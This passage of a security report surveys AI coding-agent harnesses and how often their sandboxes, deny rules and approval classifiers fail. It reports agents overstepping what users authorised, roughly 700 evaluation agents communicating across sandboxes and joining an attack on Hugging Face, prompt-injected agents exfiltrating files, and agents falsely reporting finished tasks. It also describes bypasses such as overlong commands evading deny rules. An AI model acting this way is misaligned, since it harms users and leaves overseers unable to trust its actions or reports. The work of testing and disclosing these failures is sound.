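Isolation can also fail inside a developer's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company intends agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents in a July cybersecurity evaluation had communicated anyway. They used an internal service that all of them could reach, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had separate sandboxes, but nobody had designed the shared service to keep its users apart. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early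 July did not know how significant it was. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more evidence than an advisory provides. However, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products, so the incident is weak evidence of how well Codex's sandbox protects customers.

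### Bugs and misleading claims

Every fault in the table made some expectation false, but not necessarily because a claim was misleading. It helps to ask whether the developer had built a mechanism that normally worked as described, and whether the developer knew about the exception. It also matters whether a developer who learned of the mismatch corrected the code, the description or neither.

The linked-file fault and the Codex fault look like ordinary bugs. Claude Code enforced deny rules and Codex had a sandbox, but each safeguard failed in a situation its developers had apparently overlooked. The developers then changed the code to do what they had promised.

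The issue in Check Point's first report is closer to a misleading claim. The hook worked normally and the user had agreed to proceed, but the wording of the warning led people to expect another chance to refuse. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this, and it corrected the wording.

A mismatch between documentation and code is more serious when the developers already know how the code behaves. Anthropic's developers wrote the limit on long commands into the code, so they could have found, without an outside researcher, that it contradicted the documentation.

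The saved passwords are harder to classify. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code saves approvals in a file, and the safeguard for Git worked under the conditions described. But users who choose "don't ask again" have no reason to think they are storing a password. After four bug reports, the consequence is also hard to call unforeseeable, even if nobody with the authority to fix it had read them. OpenAI had a similar problem when one team's observations did not reach the people handling the July incident. Neither company acted in time on a failure that someone had already noticed or reported.

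A developer can also reasonably wait a short time before correcting documentation that a vulnerability report has shown to be false, provided it is working on a fix and tells users about the fault afterwards. If Anthropic or OpenAI corrected the documentation before releasing the fix, the change might show attackers where to look.

### What the number of advisories means

The harness with the fewest advisories isn't necessarily the safest choice for a company. The number of advisories depends on how many faults the product has, how many people look for them, and how many the developer publishes. Suppose one harness has 20 faults, of which researchers find ten and the developer publishes all ten, and another has 60 that nobody has looked for. The first has ten advisories and the second has none, although the second is probably less safe.

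One investigation can lead to several advisories, as it did with Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu found their second fault by looking for a way around Anthropic's new warning, and their third by continuing to examine what project settings could control. A less popular harness might have similar faults but no one willing to spend months looking for them.

The number of advisories also depends on which safeguards a product's developers promise. Nobody can report a broken deny rule in a harness that has no deny rules, so a harness like Pi could have very few advisories while offering little protection.

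Even for one product, advisories cover only some of the failures. Someone who read only Claude Code's advisories would probably miss the limit on long commands and might also miss the saved passwords.

A long list of advisories can still be a bad sign, particularly if the same boundary keeps failing. Repeated problems with Claude Code's trust question suggest that Anthropic at first fixed individual cases without removing their common cause. It now advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet. If future advisories describe more project settings that take effect too early, Anthropic will not have followed its own advice consistently.

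## Measured performance of safeguards in use

A security advisory shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. The failure rate matters most for approval prompts and approval classifiers, which rely on the judgement of a person or a model and will sometimes be wrong even when the code works. Anthropic has published error rates for both, and outside researchers have run their own tests. Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of unwanted actions in Anthropic's test and 81% in the first independent one. Most of that gap comes from differences in the tasks used and in what each test counted as unauthorised.

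### Anthropic's figures of May 2026

Anthropic reported in May that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of approval prompts. The figure covers all prompts, most of them presumably for harmless commands, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions users approved. If ten of every 1,000 prompts concerned something harmful, users who refused 70 prompts could have refused all ten or none. The figure does weaken the case for Claude Code's original design, which relied on users to check every write, shell command and network request. Anthropic now says that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have switched from checking each step to watching the work.

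The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, or from 100 to 16. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped or files saved. If users still approved 93% of the remaining 16 prompts, they would refuse about one, but the rate could differ because these prompts concern actions the sandbox does not already permit. Only people who turn the sandbox on benefit from the reduction.

In the test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approval classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The test used only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach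 that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more interruptions. The classifier's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but on its own it would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut the wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

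The prompt-injection figures are for the model Claude Opus 4.7, not Claude Code as a whole. On a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time, so repetition alone could account for the increase. The 100-attempt figure is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

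### Two failures that Anthropic disclosed

In the internal exercise, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same pasted prompt, so the 96% rate shows how reliably Claude followed that prompt and doesn't estimate how often similar tricks would work. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Low prompt-injection success rates offer little reassurance about this kind of attack, because the instructions came from the user.

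The other failure involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to approved addresses. An outsider reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the approved list and the upload went through. Anthropic has since restricted that connection to the session's own credentials.

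The virtual machine was not breached, and the network filter correctly recognised an approved address. The mistake was assuming that an approved address was safe. Anthropic now says that each entry on a list of approved addresses grants access to every function available there. Zechner had already warned that an agent could get around such a list. Claude Code's sandbox also relies on one.

### People and classifiers on the same commands

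In August Anthropic provided a count of harmful actions that people approve, which the 93% figure did not include. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers refused six that the classifier allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

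This is strong evidence that clicking through prompts out of habit protects people poorly, though the exact rate may not carry over to real work. The testers were not using their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they seem willing to review less routine requests. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

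Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in them. Of the flagged sessions that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

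Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on others Anthropic had not seen. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Testing on unseen attacks makes this result more convincing than a retest on familiar ones, although Anthropic warns that neither rate applies to ordinary use.

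Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models. Auto mode explains little of this result, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Claude Code ran with approvals off and no added safeguards. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore shows mainly that the newer models resisted attacks developed on their predecessor.

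In the same evaluation, Codex had a higher attack success rate without its safeguards. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review. Full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of this large reduction. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with a web page. One success is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the rate is above zero, despite the result of zero in 720. Rehberger recommends relying on a sandbox and network controls instead of the model's output.

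OpenAI says that with auto-review, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees. Like Anthropic's 93%, these figures don't measure how many of the approved actions were harmful. OpenAI tells users that auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and that it evaluates only actions for which Codex requests permission to cross a boundary.

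### Independent tests of approval classifiers

The classifier's accuracy matters more now that auto mode is the default. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent test of it. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Each request had a clear purpose but left something open, such as exactly which items the agent could touch. The researchers checked 253 state-changing actions against an answer key. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that the key ruled out.

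Part of the explanation is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code approves edits inside the project folder without running it. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anthropic had disclosed this exemption and justified it by saying that users can review such edits through version control. Someone who read that disclosure would know about the exemption, but probably not that it could cover more than a third of the consequential actions in a test.

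Even among the 160 actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to a different workload rather than a contradiction. That explanation is fair, but they describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic. It came from the 52 selected cases, and only Anthropic's rate of wrongly blocked calls came from ordinary traffic.

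In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a harness from Alibaba's Qwen team (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The three classifiers blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of them could distinguish out-of-scope actions from permitted ones.

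Claude Code's 54% is best compared with the April figure of 70.3%, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the classifier. The difference is weak evidence of improvement, because when they submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier missed ten on one occasion and 16 on another.

Yang and colleagues also found that the checkers did so badly because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the user had not mentioned this limit, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's.

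Adding the missing rules to the requests cut misses to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and wrongly blocked actions fell to 2–3%. The researchers took these rules from the answer key, so real users, who will forget some of their own limits, should expect a smaller improvement. The agents themselves benefited more than the classifiers. In 384 complete reruns with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

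The requests do not fully explain the classifier's failures. Anthropic says the classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The company's examples of actions that auto mode is designed to block include cancelling a job that the agent picked by its similar name, because the job might be someone else's, and deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The 128 requests cover the same kinds of work. A reader of these examples would expect the classifier to stop most overreach of this kind, but it stopped less than half in both outside tests. Anthropic disclosed that the classifier makes mistakes, but its 17% figure gives too favourable an impression of how the classifier handles vague requests.

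Giving Codex and Qwen Code a stronger checking model did not reduce their misses. Claude Code's misses on the 24 actions fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to perform the second stage of the check and the harness treats a refusal as a block. The harness also blocked many more permitted actions for the same reason.

The table shows how much Claude Code's results depend on what a test counts.

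| Test of Claude Code | Actions that it should have stopped | Share it missed | Permitted actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff sessions | 52 overeager actions that people had noticed | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary tool calls |
| Anthropic, artificial data theft | 1,000 attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not applicable |
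| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Out-of-scope actions on vague requests | 81% | Not reported separately |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | The same, without edits inside the project | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 actions | 8% | 2% |

A miss rate also has to be combined with how often the agent oversteps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by turning approval checks off and giving agents 500 harmless tasks with opportunities to do too much. When both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of runs and OpenHands, which stops to ask more often, in 1.1%.

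Suppose 1,000 such tasks in Claude Code produce 277 overreaching actions, one for each run that oversteps. A classifier that misses 17% of them would let 47 through, and one that misses 81% would let 224 through. The same number of tasks in OpenHands would produce 11 overreaching actions, and the weaker classifier would let about nine through. These totals are only illustrative because the rates come from different tests, but a harness that gives the model fewer occasions to overstep may protect users more than an accurate classifier does.

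### HarnessAudit

An agent can misuse information without requesting anything an approval classifier would stop. HarnessAudit, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), examines everything agents do during 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare, legal compliance and software engineering. In most tests, several agents share the work, each with its own role and permissions. The researchers log every tool call, every file or record accessed, and every message sent, then compare the log with rules that the agents cannot see.

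They tested ten configurations: seven models in OpenClaw, two Claude models in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in Codex. Each task receives a score between 0 and 1:

overall score = safety adherence × (0.7 × task completion + 0.15 × action validity + 0.15 × stability)

Safety adherence averages the rates at which an agent uses only permitted tools, accesses only permitted resources and shares only permitted information. Action validity measures whether the intermediate steps were correct and necessary. Stability measures how well the agent copes with prompt injection, ambiguous goals and technical errors. Because the rest of the score is multiplied by safety adherence, an agent that finishes its work with a safety adherence of 0.5 can score at most 0.5 overall. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had the highest task completion, 0.82, but its safety adherence of 0.43 reduced its overall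 score to 0.29.

The highest overall score in Liu and colleagues' results is 0.41, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, although they write that the best was 0.32. The 0.32 is the best score for a harness from a model's own developer, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither score is a percentage of safe runs, because unfinished work also lowers the score. Gemini in OpenClaw broke fewer rules than any other configuration, but its score is low partly because it left much of the work unfinished.

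Violations clustered in access to resources and in the information that agents passed to one another. When agents broke the resource rules, they had usually chosen a suitable tool but used it on the wrong file or record. Adherence to these rules was 0.34 and 0.21 for the two Claude models in Claude Code and 0.14 for Codex. Agents that broke the information rules had mostly sent sensitive information to an agent they were allowed to contact. Longer runs contained more violations, and teams did worse than single agents. For example, adherence to the tool rules fell from 0.91 with one agent to 0.64 with several.

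Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had the most extensive sandboxing of the eleven harnesses they read, and that OpenClaw had no sandbox. Yet in HarnessAudit, GPT-5.4 scored 0.34 for safety adherence in Codex, tied for the lowest of the ten configurations, and 0.53 in OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger number of actions the model took in Codex. A sandbox would not have prevented most of the violations, because it can block access to a folder but does not check whether an agent is opening the right customer's record through a service it is allowed to use.

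HarnessAudit is a poor test of whether a developer's stated safeguards work, because the researchers wrote the limits for each task themselves. The agents also had to infer some of those limits, as they did with the vague requests in the classifier tests. The low scores still show how much the sandbox leaves unprotected when a user relies on it alone.

### OpenClaw without its recommended protections

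*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a less controlled test. In February 2026, twenty invited researchers tried over two weeks to break six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and access to a chat server. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret that a stranger had asked it to keep.

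These results are weak evidence about OpenClaw's stated safeguards, because the researchers did not use them. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents are not meant for several users at once, and people the owner does not trust should not be able to message them directly. The researchers ignored both points and gave the agents unrestricted shell access, which the default settings do not. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to establish that such failures occur, not to estimate how often. The study is good evidence that OpenClaw's warning is justified, but it provides no evidence that an agent set up as recommended would fail in the same ways.

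Several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. In Adversa AI's test of deny rules, Claude likewise gave an incorrect assurance about what its harness would prevent. A tester who relies on an agent's account of what it did, or of what its harness would prevent, could record a failed safeguard as working.

### What testing and code reading each miss

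Tests rarely cover unusual conditions. None of these benchmarks was designed to produce the very long commands that got past Claude Code's deny rules. Adversa AI found that weakness by reading the source code. The benchmarks would not have detected the hidden marker either, because it had no visible effect on the agent's work.

Each test result also comes from one configuration. Yang and colleagues tested the classifier that Claude Code runs from the user's machine, so the rates they measured may not hold for sessions in which Anthropic's servers judge the actions. Anthropic can change what runs on its servers without releasing a new version, so a result can go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing.

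Reading the code shows that a classifier exists, what information it receives and what happens when it gives no answer, but not how often it is wrong. The code also doesn't show that people stop reading prompts after the first fifty, or that agents edit files instead when a command is missing. Code reading is also poor at finding faults that lie in an assumption when each part works as its developers intended, as happened with Cowork's approved address. A test that checked only whether the filter rejected unapproved addresses would have missed that fault too.

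Yang and colleagues learned more in the November study by doing both. Qwen Code is open source, so they could rebuild its checking procedure and test nine models in it on the same actions. With Codex, they could compare the reviewer's separate ratings for authorisation and risk with its final decisions. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. OpenAI could correct this by changing how the two ratings are combined, whereas the miss rate alone would have suggested that the reviewer had failed to detect the poor authorisation.

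## What developers disclose in their documents

Most people choose an agent without testing it or reading its code, so they depend largely on what its developer has written about it. The AI Agent Index, which university researchers published in February 2026, is the broadest survey of such documents. It lists a dedicated system card for only four agents. Developers often explain the harness in their user manuals, but the safety test results they publish are mostly about the model.

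### How the researchers built the Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) started *The 2025 AI Agent Index* with 95 candidates, which they found by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini research questions. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a goal through several steps, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed a large audience or an important developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks.

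Thirty products met the criteria: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms for automating office work. Products had to handle general tasks, which excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI qualified because people can use them for other work too. Only these three are also among the eleven harnesses whose source code Barbaste and colleagues read.

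The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all. Eight concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties (rewards for reporting vulnerabilities) and known incidents. The researchers used only public information, including what they could see in a product's interface. They ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent.

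A second researcher reviewed every entry. On 12 December 2025 the group sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of the companies responded in any form, and they gave substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore rest on the researchers' reading alone.

### What they found

| Disclosure | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| System card specific to the agent | 4 of 30 |
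| Internal safety results | 5 of 30 |
| Outside testing | 3 of 30 (no information for 23) |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| No guardrails described | 9 of 30 |
| Bug bounty or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 of 30 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 of 30 |
| Company-wide AI safety framework | 15 of 30 |

The figures for outside testing do not account for four agents. Claude Code may be one of them, because its entry cites an outside benchmark but Staufer and colleagues do not name Claude Code among the three agents with outside testing.

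Most of the blank fields in the Index concern safety. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 fields (8%). Enterprise platforms had the most gaps, with 69 of 104 safety fields blank, compared with 24 of 40 for browser agents and 42 of 96 for chat products. One reason is that enterprise developers often leave protection to their customers. For seven of the 13 platforms, developers describe guardrails that a customer can set up, but no sandboxing or other containment.

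### The Claude Code entry

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The table lists the main safeguards in the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry and shows how far a reader could check each one from public documents.

| Stated safeguard | Checkable from documents alone? | What else a reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty programme | Yes | Nothing, to confirm that it exists |
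| Optional sandbox for shell commands | Partly: its scope and the need to turn it on | Harness code, to see which commands run inside it |
| Permission rules, and approval for commands and edits | Partly: the rules and their order | Harness code or tests, to see whether the rules always hold |
| Writing only in the starting folder and its subfolders | Partly: other pages describe exceptions | Harness code or tests |
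| Scanning of untrusted content for prompt injection | No | Server code or tests |
| Training the model to refuse malicious instructions | No | Tests of the model |
| Blocked websites, and confirmation before purchases | No | Harness code, to see whether Claude Code has them |
| A way to pause or stop the agent at any time | No | Using the program |

The entry in the permissions row is correct but reveals little. Claude Code did have permission rules, but outsiders had to read the leaked code to learn that a very long command could make it ask the user for approval instead of enforcing a deny rule. The statement about writing is too broad, because a command that the user approves to run outside the sandbox can presumably write wherever the user can. A careful reader could work this out by comparing Anthropic's pages.

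The blocked websites and purchase confirmations look like safeguards for a browser agent, but the same entry says that Claude Code acts through files, shell commands and connected tools, and mentions no browser. Anthropic may have written the passage about Claude products in general, and the researchers may have applied all of it to Claude Code.

Part of the entry is also out of date. It describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with explicit approval required for edits and commands. That was true on 31 December 2025, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default.

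The evaluation fields have a different problem. The entries for risks, internal results, outside testing and benchmarks all cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. That card is relevant to an agent, since it has a section on agentic misuse and reports a Gray Swan benchmark on tool use. But the researchers' instructions were not to count tests of a model alone unless a developer put them in context, and the entry cites no card for Claude Code itself. Another of the four cards that they call agent-specific is for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which is also a model and not one of the 30 products, so the count of four is probably too high.

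### Blank fields and filled ones

A developer can test a product thoroughly and publish nothing, in which case the Index would show no testing. The Index acknowledges that it may have missed internal evaluations, as well as documents in languages other than English and Chinese. A confirmed absence is much more informative than "None found", which doesn't tell a buyer whether a safeguard exists. If the Index had included Pi, whose developers state openly that it has no sandbox, the sandbox field would have read "None", and a buyer would have known to supply one.

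Whether a field is blank also depends on the researchers' judgement. The University of Cambridge's 20 February announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reported 198 blank fields out of 1,350. The revised paper reports 227. The number of agents with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight. The share of blank safety fields fell from 64% to 60% for browser agents but rose from 63% to 66% for enterprise platforms. Both versions describe the same 30 products on the same date, so these differences come from revisions to the survey, not from changes in what developers disclosed. The main counts, for system cards, internal results and outside testing, stayed the same.

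Filled fields average 14 words and can contain very little information. HubSpot, for example, discloses that an outside company carried out penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) on its Breeze agents, but gives no methods or results. A filled field can also contain bad news. Claude Code's entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign under known incidents, and this disclosure counted towards its score of eight out of eight. The score measures how much a reader can find out, so ranking products' safety by it would be a mistake.

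A survey of documents cannot detect a function that the documents leave out. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's hidden marker after the Index's cut-off date, but even if it had come earlier, it would not have changed any of the Index's fields.

### A later survey of coding harnesses

The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. The two existing editions provide little evidence of trends, because the researchers cut the number of agents from 67 to 30 and, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, kept only nine fields unchanged.

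In the closest later survey, *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses, using official documents and, where available, source code collected up to 31 August 2026. Of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and they could not settle the other 112. The Index recorded what developers of general-purpose agents had said, so comparing the two sets of figures would not show whether disclosure had improved.

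The later survey does show that access to code helps settle questions about harnesses. Zhu and colleagues could not settle 69 of 130 questions about closed-source harnesses (53%), compared with 43 of 270 about open-source ones (16%). They could not establish whether any of the 13 closed-source products filters out prompt injection. They counted Claude Code as open-source because they had source code recovered from a source map. At most one of its ten mechanisms was unresolved or absent, while the average closed-source product had about five unresolved. Anthropic's unusually full documentation probably explains some of that difference.

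Users have to turn on 109 of the 205 confirmed mechanisms themselves, including 30 of the 31 read-only modes. A buyer who compares feature lists could easily overestimate what a new installation does.

The ratings are less certain than they appear from the totals. Two researchers and three language models judged each combination separately, and a rating normally needed three of the five votes. The researchers agreed closely when both gave a definite answer, but that happened for only 192 combinations, while the study reached a definite rating for 288. In at least 96 of those 288, one or both researchers had found the evidence insufficient or contradictory, and the language models' votes usually decided the result.

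### Test results for models, manuals for harnesses

Developers commonly publish pre-deployment test results in a model card or system card, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of these cards are becoming more detailed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of publications by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, identifies OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first for a standard model release to report how much a monitor gains from reading the model's written reasoning. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index as finding that average transparency had fallen, with developers most secretive about training data and computing power. Both findings concern models, so they cannot show whether developers now disclose more about permissions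 or sandboxes.

Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model and disclose little about the agent built on it. His description fits published safety evaluations, but is less accurate for technical documentation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* includes a sample record for Claude Code compiled from public documents. All 12 fields that describe a release are filled in, including the sandbox, the permission rules and the tools, although the values do not all come from one version.

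The other three required fields describe a single run's settings at the start, any important changes along the way and the state at the end. Claude Code does not produce these records, though its logs allow a partial reconstruction. A customer could therefore understand the permission system well and still struggle to prove which rules applied when an agent deleted something.

The same paper argues for describing permissions and sandboxing separately, because each can fail while the other works. An agent can delete a file it should have left alone without leaving its sandbox, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a program that has escaped the sandbox. The Index gives sandboxing its own field, but its guardrails field for Claude Code combines model training, prompt-injection scanning and permission rules. Readers therefore cannot tell from that field how much of the protection depends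 on the model's behaviour.

Manuals seldom report how often a safeguard fails. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish such figures for their approval classifiers in 2026, mostly after the Index's cut-off date. The figures cover one part of each harness and appeared in separate articles, so someone who read only the model's system card could miss them.

Test results for a model can also poorly predict how the product behaves. After the July incident, OpenAI developed a new test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in a production harness with its system prompt instead of the research set-up. The figure comes from one of OpenAI's own tests, but a difference that large makes a score hard to interpret unless the developer also describes the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without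 Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists sandboxing, file access and network access among the minimum details to publish with a benchmark result.

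## Does hiding harness code protect users?

Developers could fill many of the gaps in their documents by publishing the harness code, but attackers could read it too. Engineers call reliance on a secret design "security through obscurity", and they have argued about it since the nineteenth century. For most parts of a harness, their arguments support safeguards that work even when attackers know the code. The case for secrecy is stronger for classifiers and abuse detection, which attackers can adapt to once they understand them, and for flaws the developer has not yet fixed.

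### Ciphers, keys and open design

The best-known rule against secret designs comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), a French article on military ciphers. In it, Kerckhoffs lists six requirements for a cipher that many commanders will use for years. One is that the system, by which he meant tables, codebooks and machines, must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The key, a small piece of information that the correspondents share, still had to be secret, and they had to be able to change it at will.

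Kerckhoffs reasoned that if enough people carry a secret system, any battle may expose it, even if the junior officers are loyal. He accepted that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could use many ingenious methods. His rule therefore assumes wide distribution, long use and a key that the users can replace. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the rule often forget the replaceable key. A developer can reasonably rely on a secret if few people hold it and the developer can change it quickly after a loss. This is true of a password but not of half a million lines of code on customers' computers, which many people hold and the developer cannot quickly change.

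Saltzer and Schroeder apply the same idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). If protection depends on keys rather than a secret design, many reviewers can examine the design without endangering anyone, and sceptical users can check that it meets their needs. They also consider it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

Another of their principles explains why outside review matters for deny rules. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission usually blocks something legitimate, so users notice it, but a mistake in one that forbids actions lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Finding such a mistake takes a deliberate search, which is easier with the code.

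This argument assumes that competent people actually examine the code. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox lasted from October 2025 until Anthropic fixed it in March 2026, although the company had published the sandbox code. Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings, not absolute rules, so a secret component calls for closer review but may still be sound.

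### Anderson's equivalence

In 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved that, under standard assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from a model of how software becomes more reliable with testing. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the rate at which further hours expose new flaws is roughly

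failure rate ≈ K / t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* hours are then worth only *t*/λ, so more flaws remain. But each hour of an attacker's work is also worth only 1/λ as much, and the two effects cancel out:

failure rate ≈ (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Suppose a product resists attack for 10,000 hours on average after 10,000 hours of testing with the source. If λ is 5, the same testing without the source is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with it. But an attacker without the source also takes five times as long to find the remaining flaws, so the product still resists attack for 10,000 hours on average.

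The proof assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. It also assumes that hiding the code hinders both sides equally, which is not quite true of a closed harness, because the developer's testers have the source. Anderson replies that outside users soon do far more testing than the developer's staff. That is plausible for faults that interrupt people's work, but ordinary use rarely reveals a deny rule that fails to block something.

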